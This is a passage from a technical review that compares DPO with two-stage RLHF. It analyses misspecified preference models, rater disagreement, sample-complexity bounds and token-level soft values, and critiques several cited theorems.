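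In the cycle, the best-fitting score is the same for every response by symmetry, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its excess risk is 0.111 on each pair of different responses. Two thirds of random pairs contain different responses, so the average excess risk is 0.074, against an upper bound of 0.083. The lower bound of 0.024 is loose because the proof replaces a factor of $\delta(1-\delta)$ with the smaller $\delta^2$; keeping the original factor gives 0.066.

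Misspecification does much less damage in the example without a cycle. The best score predicts 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C. It ranks the responses correctly, and its excess risk is only 0.0074.

The score with the lowest loss may not be the most accurate. In the cycle, maximum likelihood selects the constant score because it minimizes the loss, but that score matches raters' choices half the time, counting ties as half. Ranking $y_1$ over $y_2$ over $y_3$ would match them 58% of the time, because it gets two of the three majorities right.

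Theorem 12 is the full form of the bound mentioned in the first section. For a network fitted to $n$ comparisons, the excess risk is at most

$$C\,(LN)^{-4\kappa/d}+\frac{\mathcal I(f^*)}{24}+8\,\mathfrak R_n+2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The first term, the approximation error, depends on depth $L$ and width $N$, up to constants, on the number of input coordinates $d$, and on the smoothness $\kappa$ of $s^*$, which is at most 1. The last two terms bound the estimation error. $\mathfrak R_n$ measures how well the network can fit random labels, and $B$ is the limit on its scores.

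With unlimited data and a large enough network, only the triangle-curl term remains, but the guarantee for the other terms is weak at realistic sizes. With 100 input coordinates and $\kappa=1$, halving the first term requires $LN$ to grow by a factor of $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. With $B=1$ and 10,000 comparisons, the last term is 0.058 at 95% confidence, nearly as large as the structural term in the cycle.

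### Why this error favours neither method

Both methods predict choices from score differences, so the same triangle-curl applies to both. If neither class is restricted, the two methods return the same policy, by the earlier argument for equal classes. Wills and colleagues analyse only DPO's risk, but they note that Theorem 7 gives a test for any method that uses score differences.

In the cycle with equally likely responses, both methods return the reference policy at any beta. With unequal frequencies, the response they favor depends on how often each one appears in the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy produces $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the pairs come from it. The best-fitting scores are then 0.38, 0 and −0.38. $y_1$ scores highest because raters prefer it to $y_2$, the most common response. At a beta of 0.1, both methods produce $y_1$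 94% of the time, although raters prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$.

Fresh labels helped both methods in the previous section, but here they can make both methods cycle among responses. Suppose developers using either method refit on pairs from the latest policy alone, with unlimited labels. The next policy produces $y_3$ more than 99% of the time, because $y_3$ beats $y_1$. The policy after that produces $y_2$, and the one after that returns to $y_1$.

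### Can a reward model absorb the error?

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between a true preference probability and the probability that the best-fitting reward $r^*$ predicts. According to Theorem 3.7, DPO loses value at least in proportion to $\gamma$, while two-stage RLHF loses at most a multiple of $\gamma^2$. If so, RLHF would lose much less value than DPO when $\gamma$ is small.

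The theorem assumes that the reward class contains some reward within a multiple of $\gamma^2$ of $r^*$. As the previous section showed, maximum likelihood need not choose such a reward even when the class contains it. Guo argues that a rich enough reward model "absorbs the first-order bias", but does not show that training selects the reward near $r^*$.

The thesis's own noise model provides a counterexample. A fraction $\gamma$ of labels are coin flips, so a true reward difference of $d^*$ leads to a preference probability of $(1-\gamma)\sigma(d^*)+\gamma/2$. Guo calculates the reward difference that DPO learns from these labels. A flexible reward model fitted to the same labels with the same loss learns the same difference:

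$$d=\sigma^{-1}\big((1-\gamma)\sigma(d^*)+\gamma/2\big)\approx d^*-\gamma\sinh d^*.$$

If $d^*$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, both methods learn a difference of 0.885. Both methods' errors are first-order in $\gamma$. Extra capacity doesn't help, because it lets the reward model fit the noisy probabilities more exactly. A smaller reward class might help if it contained the true reward but not the distorted one, and the matching restriction on the policy class would help DPO in the same way.

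This calculation treats $r^*$ as the reward before the noise. The thesis's definition suggests that $r^*$ is instead the reward that best fits the noisy labels, in which case unrestricted DPO and the reward model both learn exactly $r^*$. The two methods agree under either interpretation.

A first-order reward error is also not enough to support the claim about DPO. By the squared bound in the previous section, such an error lowers regularized value by only order $\gamma^2$ when the policy class is unrestricted. In the two-response example, with an even reference and a beta of 0.5, a $\gamma$ of 0.1 reduces regularized value by 0.0015, and a $\gamma$ of 0.05 reduces it by 0.0004. Expected reward falls in proportion to $\gamma$, by 0.026 and 0.013, but equally for both methods.

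Guo also simulated the methods with 500 items. These are the expected rewards for the widest network tested, with the loss relative to $\gamma=0$ in brackets:

| $\gamma$ | DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 (0.120) | 0.886 (0.056) |
| 0.2 | 0.734 (0.210) | 0.841 (0.101) |

RLHF's loss was about half of DPO's. But doubling $\gamma$ multiplied RLHF's loss by 1.8, whereas quadratic growth would have multiplied it by 4. The simulation therefore shows an advantage for RLHF but does not support the theorem's explanation of it. Network capacity seems to matter, since at a $\gamma$ of 0.1, widening the network from 256 to 4,096 units raised RLHF's reward from 0.831 to 0.886, but DPO's only from 0.817 to 0.824.

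Theorem 3.7 therefore gives no sound reason to prefer RLHF when the preference model is wrong. An estimator designed to tolerate this kind of error could change the comparison, but ordinary maximum likelihood is not designed for that.

### When the pairs themselves break the model

Misspecification can come from the way developers build a dataset as well as from the raters. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the distribution of winning and losing responses and make no assumption about a true reward. They prove that if the winner and the loser are independent draws given the prompt, the data fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The score of a response is then

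$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the distributions of winners and losers. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the score measures quality. Suppose developers always label a strong model's answer as the winner and a weak model's answer as the loser. The Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but the score measures which of the two models was more likely to write the response.

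Pukdee and colleagues show that when the data don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood still returns the weighted projection described earlier for DPO, even if no true reward exists.

Preference data may not fit the Bradley–Terry model even when there is a true reward. In one common recipe, developers generate $N$ responses, pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies this recipe with a judge who never makes a mistake. The winner and loser come from the same batch, so they are not independent, and the Bradley–Terry model generally fails. The better response also wins every comparison, so an unbounded reward model has no finite best fit.

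For bounded, convex reward classes, the fitted reward differences approach a Bradley–Terry target as $N$ grows. The mean squared distance between them falls at least as fast as $1/(N-1)$ with random losers and exponentially with worst-of-$N$ losers. The target preserves the true ranking but not the true scale. With random losers and many possible responses, a response's target score is roughly $(N-1)\log F$, where $F$ is the fraction of responses it beats. The scores of a 90th-percentile response and the median response therefore differ by about 1.8 when $N$ is 4 and 4.1 when $N$ is 8. As a result, developers who change $N$ without adjusting beta change how far the policy moves, under either method.

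### Pooling raters who disagree

Pooled labels can violate the Bradley–Terry model even if every rater follows it. Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters rank three responses in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and each group gives its first, second and third choices rewards of 6, 3 and 0. Across all raters, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 64% of the time. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 instead, each win rate falls to 53% and the triangle-curl bound on excess risk falls from 0.026 to 0.001. The groups still rank the responses in conflicting orders, but averaging can hide most of that disagreement.

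Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss on pooled preferences exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises when a model's features cannot distinguish responses that raters treat differently. The *agreement cost* arises when no score fits the preferences that remain visible through those features. More detailed features reduce the embedding loss but can expose more preference cycles. Dong and colleagues conclude that an intermediate level of detail can be best.

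That conclusion can't hold for the best-fitting reward with unlimited data. More detailed features still allow every reward that the coarser ones allowed, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. In the paper's own example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. The lowest excess loss is 0.038 whether the features distinguish all the responses, some of them or none, so more detail only moves the loss from one part to the other.

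Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate dimension, both in synthetic data and in datasets such as joke ratings and sushi rankings. If the larger feature sets contained the smaller ones, the reward models' results must be due to imperfect fitting. For DPO, they kept one policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within groups of similar responses, so the results don't show how a retrained DPO policy would perform.

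The inequality behind the lower bounds in their theorems multiplies the squared embedding error by 2 for both reward models and DPO. The theorems state a factor of 8 for DPO, but this fails in the three-response example, where it would require an excess loss of at least 0.148 when the features distinguish nothing. The corrected bounds do not show that DPO is affected more.

A model can also predict pooled choices perfectly and still lead to a policy that serves users badly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge policies by average utility across users, each of whom follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 19% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value $a$ at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Suppose also that a user picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. Pooled choices between any two responses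 then split almost exactly 50–50. The triangle-curl is practically zero, a constant reward fits, and both methods return the reference policy. Yet the average utility of $a$ is 0.19, against 0.08 for any other response.

No method can identify $a$ from data in which each user provides only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's. They prove that, at this strength of preference, no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.34 when there are many responses. Without a limit on the KL divergence, two-stage RLHF guarantees a distortion of at most 5.5. Their analysis lets the policy be any distribution over responses, and under this assumption DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

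A limit on the KL divergence can make the distortion of both methods grow exponentially with the strength of preferences. For an example with modest numbers, suppose 5% of users value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0, while 95% value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.22 and $b$ at 0. Then $b$ beats $c$ 5.9% of the time, and $a$ beats $c$ 5.0% of the time. If almost every comparison involves $c$, the fitted reward ranks $b$ above $a$. But users prefer $a$ to $b$ 70% of the time in direct comparisons, and $a$ has four times the average utility of $b$.

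Ranking $a$ and $b$ wrongly does no harm if the policy can produce $c$. But if the reference policy produces $a$ and $b$ equally often, and $c$ so rarely that it stays negligible after training, then both RLHF and DPO produce $b$ about 84% of the time at a beta of 0.1.

The reversal requires a large mismatch between the data and the reference policy. When both responses in a pair are independent draws from one source, that source must produce $c$ more than 45 times as often as either $a$ or $b$. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers can choose the pairs in any way. They leave open how large the distortion can be under a KL limit when the pairs come from the reference policy.

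## Which method needs fewer comparisons when both models are correct?

If both models can represent the truth, neither method is biased, and with unlimited comparisons they return the same policy. With a finite dataset, their estimation errors can still differ. Nika and colleagues were the first to compare these errors. They conclude that RLHF does better with few comparisons and DPO with many, but their theorems establish neither claim. With few comparisons, the bounds for both methods exceed the largest possible loss. With many, DPO's apparent advantage arises because the proof for DPO is tighter than the one for RLHF.

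### The two rates

Nika and colleagues again assume linear rewards, with $d_R$ features, and loglinear policies, with $d_P$ features. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no feature vector is longer than 1. The true reward lies in the reward class, the best regularized policy lies in the policy class, and training finds the exact optimum on the finite dataset. Leaving out logarithms and a small stabilizing term, their Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 state that, with high probability,

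$$G(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = D + \Theta\!\left(\Lambda_R\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\right), \qquad G(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = D + \Theta\!\left(\frac{\Lambda_P\, d_P}{\beta n}\right).$$

As in the bounds for a misspecified reward model, $D$ is the difference between the gap $G$ in expected reward and the regularized gap, and $\Lambda$ grows when the comparisons cover the features poorly. The $\Theta$ denotes a lower bound as well as an upper one.

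Each dimension is the number of unknowns that a method has to estimate from labels. The reward stage of RLHF is a logistic regression with $d_R$ unknown weights. The policy stage uses no further labels, so $d_P$ doesn't appear. DPO fits the policy's $d_P$ weights by logistic regression.

In a logistic regression, the squared error of the weights is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of labels. In DPO, beta multiplies every weight inside the logistic function, so a small beta makes the labels less sensitive to the weights. The squared error becomes $d_P/(\beta^2 n)$. (A lemma in the paper's appendix has $\beta$ where it needs $\beta^2$. Taken literally, it would give a rate of $d_P/n$ in the theorem, but the theorem as stated is right.)

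The two proofs then turn this error into a loss of value in different ways. For RLHF, Nika and colleagues bound the regularized gap by

$$\sum_{x,y}\rho(x)\,\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)-\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(y\mid x)\big)\big(r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\hat r$ is the learned reward. They then bound the difference between the policies by a constant, which leaves a bound proportional to the reward error, of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. For DPO, they start from the fact that the regularized gap is beta times a KL divergence. Near its minimum a KL divergence is proportional to the squared error, so the gap is of order $\beta\times d_P/(\beta^2 n)=d_P/(\beta n)$.

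### Where the rates cross

Ignoring constants and coverage factors, the two expressions are equal when

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}=\frac{d_P}{\beta n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n=\frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 d_R}.$$

With 100 features on each side and a beta of 0.1, the two expressions cross at 10,000 comparisons, where both equal 0.1. At 1,000 comparisons, the RLHF expression is 0.32 and the DPO expression is 1. At 100,000, they are 0.032 and 0.01. Nika and colleagues describe the regimes as $n$ below $d$ and $n$ far above $d$, but with equal dimensions the expressions cross at $n = d/\beta^2$, which here is 100 times $d$.

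Beta also affects $D$, which is at most $\beta k$, where $k$ is the KL divergence from the highest-reward policy to the reference. The total for DPO is therefore at most about $\beta k + d_P/(\beta n)$. This bound is smallest at $\beta=\sqrt{d_P/(kn)}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{k\,d_P/n}$. So DPO's rate is also $1/\sqrt n$ when measured by expected reward, and Nika and colleagues say that for a tuned beta the main difference between the methods lies in the dimensions.

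This tuned bound can be very weak for language models. If the highest-reward policy always gives one response, $k$ is the negative logarithm of that response's probability under the reference policy. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.2 when $k$ is 1 and 1.4 when $k$ is 50. For a long response, $k$ can easily exceed 50.

Beta doesn't appear in RLHF's estimation term, so the formula allows it to be set to zero, but a small beta makes the assumptions of both theorems harder to satisfy. The best policy's weights equal the reference policy's weights plus 1/beta times the reward weights. If the reward weights have length 1 and beta is 0.01, the added vector has length 100. As beta shrinks further, the best policy's weights eventually exceed any fixed limit. Setting beta to zero also removes the KL penalty, which protects RLHF against reward errors.

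### Too few comparisons for either bound

Nika and colleagues note that $n$ is usually below $d$ for large language models, and they infer that RLHF has the smaller gap there. But rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 in expected reward, and a bound above 1 is uninformative. If $n$ is below both dimensions, $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is above 1, and $d_P/(\beta n)$ is above $1/\beta$. With 100 features, 50 comparisons and a beta of 0.1, the expressions are 1.4 and 20, so comparing them doesn't show which method has the smaller gap.

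Restoring the omitted terms doesn't rescue the claim. The full bound for RLHF contains a stabilizing constant $\lambda$ and a limit $F$ on the length of the reward weights:

$$\Lambda_R\sqrt{\lambda F^2+\frac{d_R+\ell}{s\,n}}.$$

Here $\ell$ grows slowly as the allowed probability of failure shrinks, and $s$ is a constant that depends on $F$. When there are fewer comparisons than features, some combination of reward features never varies in the data, so $\Lambda_R$ equals $1/\sqrt\lambda$ and the bound is at least $F$ for any $\lambda$. No reward in the class exceeds $F$, so the bound is then no tighter than the worst case.

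The coverage factors also matter at larger samples. Because feature vectors have length at most 1, $\Lambda$ is at least about $\sqrt d/2$, or 5 with 100 features, so the RLHF bound falls below 1 only after 2,500 comparisons. The factor is squared in the DPO proof, though not in the theorem, so at a beta of 0.1 the DPO bound falls below 1 only after 25,000 comparisons. Including these minimum factors moves the crossing point from 10,000 to 250,000 comparisons.

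### The same argument applied to both methods

Suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features, so that $d_R=d_P=d$, and the reference policy is loglinear. If the limits on the weights don't bind, the reward class equals the implicit reward class, so the two methods return the same policy from any finite dataset, as shown earlier. That policy's regularized gap can satisfy both upper bounds, but it can't be of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and of order $d/(\beta n)$ at once.

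The example of A and B shows that the $1/n$ rate is right for a fixed beta. The only unknown is the reward difference, whose true value is 1. With $n$ comparisons of A and B, an even reference and a beta of 0.5, the expected regularized gap of either method is about $0.53/n$. The gap falls a hundredfold, from about 0.005 after 100 comparisons to 0.00005 after 10,000, whereas at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ it would fall only tenfold.

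The lower bound that Nika and colleagues give for RLHF doesn't conflict with this. It comes from a 2023 theorem by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao about expected reward without the KL penalty. The theorem covers any policy learned from the data, so it applies equally to DPO, and it doesn't directly bound the regularized gap. Their construction also makes the reference policy optimal, so any learner with access to that policy, as both methods have, could return it and lose nothing.

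The calculation for A and B extends to any number of features. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the learned reward, or in the implicit reward for DPO. For small errors, the regularized gap is $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance of $\Delta$ under the best regularized policy, averaged over prompts. The standard large-sample formula for logistic regression then gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{regularized gap}]\approx\frac{1}{2\beta n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(A M^{-1}\big).$$

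$A$ is the covariance of the features under the best regularized policy, and $M$ is the information in one label, $\mathbb E[\sigma'(d^*)\,(\phi-\phi')(\phi-\phi')^\top]$, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of the two responses and $d^*$ is their true reward difference. If the pairs come from the reference and reward differences are small compared with both 1 and beta, then $M\approx A/2$, and the trace is twice the number of features. The expected gap becomes

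$$\frac{d_R}{\beta n}\ \text{ for RLHF}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the policy features can reproduce every reward feature. RLHF therefore estimates a special case of the model that DPO estimates, and restricting a correct model never increases this trace. So in Nika and colleagues' setting, with enough data, RLHF's expected regularized gap is no larger than DPO's to leading order. They infer the opposite for large samples.

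The cruder argument works for both methods because DPO is two-stage RLHF with the implicit reward class as its reward class. It gives DPO a bound of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. So each method has a slow bound and a fast one, and the published comparison uses the slow bound for RLHF and the fast one for DPO. The table shows the effect for 10 reward features, 100 policy features and a beta of 0.1, without constants or coverage factors.

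| Comparisons | RLHF, as published | DPO, as published | RLHF, smaller of its two bounds | DPO, smaller of its two bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 | 0.0010 |

In the published columns, DPO catches up with RLHF at 100,000 comparisons. But when both methods are analyzed the same way, RLHF stays ahead, and its advantage eventually equals the ratio of the dimensions.

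Even that advantage comes from a correct restriction on the reward that the policy class doesn't share, not from having two stages. Suppose a single prompt has three equally likely responses with true rewards 0.3, −0.3 and 0. A reward model with one parameter can represent rewards of the form $a$, $-a$ and 0, while an unrestricted policy has two free parameters. At a beta of 5, RLHF's expected gap is about $1/(5n)$ and DPO's is $2/(5n)$, so DPO needs twice as many comparisons. But a developer who knows that the rewards have this form could give DPO a policy class with one parameter, and the methods would tie.

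### Fast rates for reward-based methods

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, trace the slow rate to the same step in earlier proofs. Those proofs bound the regularized gap by the average size of the reward error, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Zhao and colleagues instead bound the gap by the squared error divided by beta, as in the squared bound for misspecified rewards, and the squared error shrinks as $1/n$.

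Their method for comparisons has two rounds. Developers first label pairs from the reference policy, fit a reward model and compute the policy it implies. They then label pairs from that policy and refit the reward model on all the data. To reach a regularized gap of $\varepsilon$, Theorem 4.7 requires numbers of labels of order

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{cov}}^2\, e^{R}\log N}{\beta^2}\ \text{ in the first round,} \qquad \frac{e^{R}\log N}{\beta\varepsilon}\ \text{ in the second.}$$

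$N$ measures the size of the reward class, and for linear rewards $\log N$ is proportional to the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor. $R$ is the range of the rewards, and $D_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is large when a reward model can be accurate on reference responses but badly wrong on others. The first round makes the reward error smaller than $\beta$ everywhere. The resulting policy is then close enough to the optimum that its responses cover those the optimal policy is likely to give, so poor coverage by the reference policy increases the number of comparisons needed only in the first round.

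The second round needs new labels, but the squared-error argument also gives RLHF a rate of $1/n$ on a fixed dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy between the learned one and the optimum makes a response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. The regularized gap is therefore at most $e^{1/\beta}/(2\beta)$ times the mean squared reward error on reference responses, which falls as $1/n$. The multiplier is about 110,000 at a beta of 0.1, so this worst-case guarantee has little practical value, but it does show that RLHF needs no extra labels to get the faster rate in $n$. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, list a bound with the same exponential factor for learning from comparisons without any correction for uncertainty. They credit that bound to Wu and colleagues (2025).

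Ji and colleagues work out the whole range of beta for a simpler problem. Their learner has a fixed dataset of noisy numerical rewards rather than comparisons. It averages the rewards for each prompt and response, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and computes the optimal policy for the result. Write $m$ for the number of prompts times the number of responses times the largest ratio of the best policy's probability to the reference probability. Up to logarithms, the regularized gap is at most

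$$\frac{m}{\beta n}\ \text{ if } n > \frac{m}{\beta^2}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

With $m$ in place of the dimension, the rate changes where Nika and colleagues' expressions cross when the dimensions are equal. But here a single reward-learning method has both rates. Zhao and colleagues find the same change in a lower bound on the number of comparisons any algorithm needs. In the worst case, reaching a small gap $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of the smaller of $\log N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. So in the example with 100 features, the point at which DPO appears to overtake RLHF, 10,000 comparisons, is where the KL penalty becomes strong enough, relative to the remaining noise, to speed up learning by either method.

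The fast rate doesn't depend on the direction of the KL divergence either. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves a $1/n$ rate when the two policies in the KL penalty are swapped, again for a method that learns rewards.

### Sequential decisions

Nika and colleagues extend their comparison to problems in which each action leads deterministically to a new state, as when writing text one token at a time. Raters compare whole trajectories from the same starting state, and the log-odds that they prefer one trajectory to the other equal the difference in total discounted reward.

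The extension replaces policies with *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state-action pair. These measures are loglinear with $d_M$ features, and the KL penalty applies to them instead of to the policy. A DPO loss follows because the state-dependent terms cancel along a trajectory, except the one at the starting state, which both trajectories share. Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 give rates of order $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF and $d_M/(\beta n)$ for DPO, again with coverage factors.

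Nika and colleagues argue that the gap between the dimensions is likely to be wider here. A simple reward for each step can require a complicated policy, because a good action depends on everything that may follow. They conclude that RLHF does better in such cases. That is a reasonable conjecture, but the theorems hold for given dimensions and don't show how far apart they are. The proofs also use the same two arguments as before, so the difference in the power of $n$ is no more informative.

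The DPO method in this extension is also hard to use. Its loss depends on the reference policy's occupancy measure, which is difficult to compute, so Nika and colleagues suggest treating the resulting term as a quantity to tune. The occupancy measure that minimizes the loss may not correspond to any policy unless training enforces extra constraints.

### How much better could any method do?

A lower bound that covers every estimator limits how far RLHF could be ahead of DPO. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* proves one. It assumes that the policy class contains the best regularized policy and that developers draw the pairs to label from a fixed distribution. Policies are softmax functions of a smooth score, which need not be linear. Once $n$ passes a threshold, Theorem 1 bounds DPO's regularized gap by

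$$\frac{C}{n}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma^\dagger\big).$$

Here $I$ is the Fisher information of the policy class at the optimum, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the implicit reward differences of the labelled pairs change with each parameter. Like $\operatorname{tr}(AM^{-1})$ above, the trace is large when the labels carry little information about the parameters that matter for the policy.

The matching lower bound is an average over possible true parameters. If these come from a smooth distribution spread over the whole policy class, any estimator that returns a policy in the class has an average gap of at least $c/n$ times the average of the same trace. Two-stage RLHF is such an estimator, so with enough data, its average gap over such a distribution can't improve on DPO's guarantee by more than a constant factor.

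The theorem doesn't rule out every advantage for RLHF. The constants $C$ and $c$ differ by an unspecified amount, so RLHF could still be better by a factor of two or ten. The theorem also doesn't cover sample sizes below its thresholds. More importantly, the lower bound doesn't apply to a smaller reward class. In the three-response example, the rewards $a$, $-a$ and 0 form a line inside a two-dimensional policy class, and a smooth distribution over the class gives that line zero probability. RLHF can halve the gap on the line, but it is biased everywhere else. Sparse rewards, which depend on only a few features, are another such case.

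Choosing which pairs to label so that the trace is smaller can also save comparisons under either method. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, reward differences are small, and neither class is restricted. Labelling the three pairs equally often gives a trace proportional to 0.182. If 75% of the labels instead compare the two most common responses and 25% compare the most common with the rarest, the trace falls to 0.149, so reaching the same gap takes 18% fewer labels. The saving is the same for RLHF and DPO because they return the same policy here.

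Han, Goyal and Ma compute their design at the reference policy because the optimum is unknown before labelling. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews with only 175 comparisons, and the selected pairs gave more reward for a given KL divergence than arbitrary pairs did. They also trained Pythia-2.8B on half of a pool of 160,800 preference pairs. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, favoured the model trained on selected pairs more often than the one trained on arbitrary pairs. Both experiments used only DPO, so they provide evidence about choosing pairs but don't compare DPO with two-stage RLHF.

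### The cost of fixed data

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove a lower bound for learning from pairs sampled only from the reference policy. Their hard case has one prompt and $d$ responses. The reference strongly favours one response, while the target policy is nearly uniform. For any estimator, Theorem 2.2 bounds the worst-case KL divergence from the target to the learned policy below by a multiple of

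$$\min\left\{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{n},\ \frac{1}{d^2}\right\},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures how poorly the reference covers the target. It grows like $e^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the distance between the logits of the two policies.

With 10 responses and $\rho=7$, the favoured response has a reference probability of 99.2%. Only about 160 of 10,000 pairs contain any of the other nine responses. The rest compare the favoured response with itself, so the learner gets no information from them.

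Kim and colleagues call the offline rate slow because the error in the policy's parameters falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. In KL divergence, the bound is of order $1/n$, which matches the fast rates above. The coverage factor adds the most to the labels needed, because it multiplies their number.

The bound also applies to two-stage RLHF on fixed data, because the reward model adds no information beyond the labels, so the final policy is one of the estimators the theorem covers. RLHF can avoid the bound by using a reward class that excludes most of the hard cases, but this again requires knowing something true about the reward. If the pairs come from another source, such as a different language model, a similar bound holds with that source's coverage.

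*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also treats poor coverage as a weakness of both methods. Suppose two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, but one estimate rests on far fewer comparisons. A cautious learner would favour the response with more comparisons, but RLHF and DPO treat both estimates as exact and so can favour the other. Guarantees for methods without such caution generally require data that cover every policy the learner might return, not just the best one.

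Collecting new labels during training reduces the coverage problem. In the on-policy DPO that Kim and colleagues study, each round labels pairs from the latest policy. If the batches are large enough, each policy covers the target better than the last, so the next batch is more informative. Kim and colleagues state that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total, compared with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$ offline.

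That logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors when labels are noisy. With only two responses, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is at least $2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, whichever policy supplies the pairs. On-policy sampling can remove most of the coverage factor, but for small $\varepsilon$ the number of labels needed still grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reward-based methods can also benefit from on-policy sampling, as the two-round procedure above does by labelling pairs from its first policy.

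## Can a simple reward be learned from less data than the policy it implies?

In the previous section, two-stage RLHF needed fewer comparisons than DPO only when its reward class was smaller than the policy class and still contained the true reward. Shi and colleagues argue that RLHF can have an advantage even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters and neither is misspecified. Their argument starts from the fact that language models generate text one token at a time.

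### The best policy, one token at a time

The best regularized policy gives a complete response $y$ the probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r^*(y)/\beta}/Z$, leaving out the prompt. Adding this up over every way of completing a partial response $h$ gives the probability of $h$:

$$\pi^*(h)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{Z}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\big].$$

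The expectation is over the completions that the reference policy would write. Define the *soft value* of $h$ as

$$Q(h)=\beta\log \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[e^{r^*(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Dividing the probability of $h$ followed by a token $a$ by the probability of $h$ gives the best policy's choice of next token:

$$\pi^*(a\mid h)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(ha)-Q(h)}{\beta}\right).$$

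The soft value of a finished response is its reward. The soft value of an unfinished response lies between the average and the highest reward of its completions, close to the average when beta is large and close to the highest when beta is small. *From r to Q* (2024) introduced this token-level view of DPO and concluded that a language model's raw scores for the next token are always the optimal soft values for some reward.

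A reward model has to encode only the reward, while a policy has to encode the reward together with the reference policy's behaviour. If developers switched to another reference policy, the reward would stay the same, but the soft value of every unfinished response could change.

This difference disappears for single-token responses. It also disappears if both models are linear in the same features of the complete response, because the two methods then return the same policy, as shown earlier.

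### One number for the reward, many for the policy

Suppose a response has two tokens, and its reward is 1 if the second token is "good" and 0 otherwise. The reference policy chooses among three first tokens with equal probability, and each leads to a good second token at a different rate. The table gives the soft values and the best policy at a beta of 0.5.

| First token | Reference probability of a good second token | Soft value | Best policy's probability of this first token |
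|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.25 | 13% |
| B | 50% | 0.72 | 33% |
| C | 90% | 0.95 | 54% |

A reward model has to learn one number here, the reward of a good second token. The policy also has to learn to favour C as the first token. Raters don't care about the first token, but C makes a good second token more likely.

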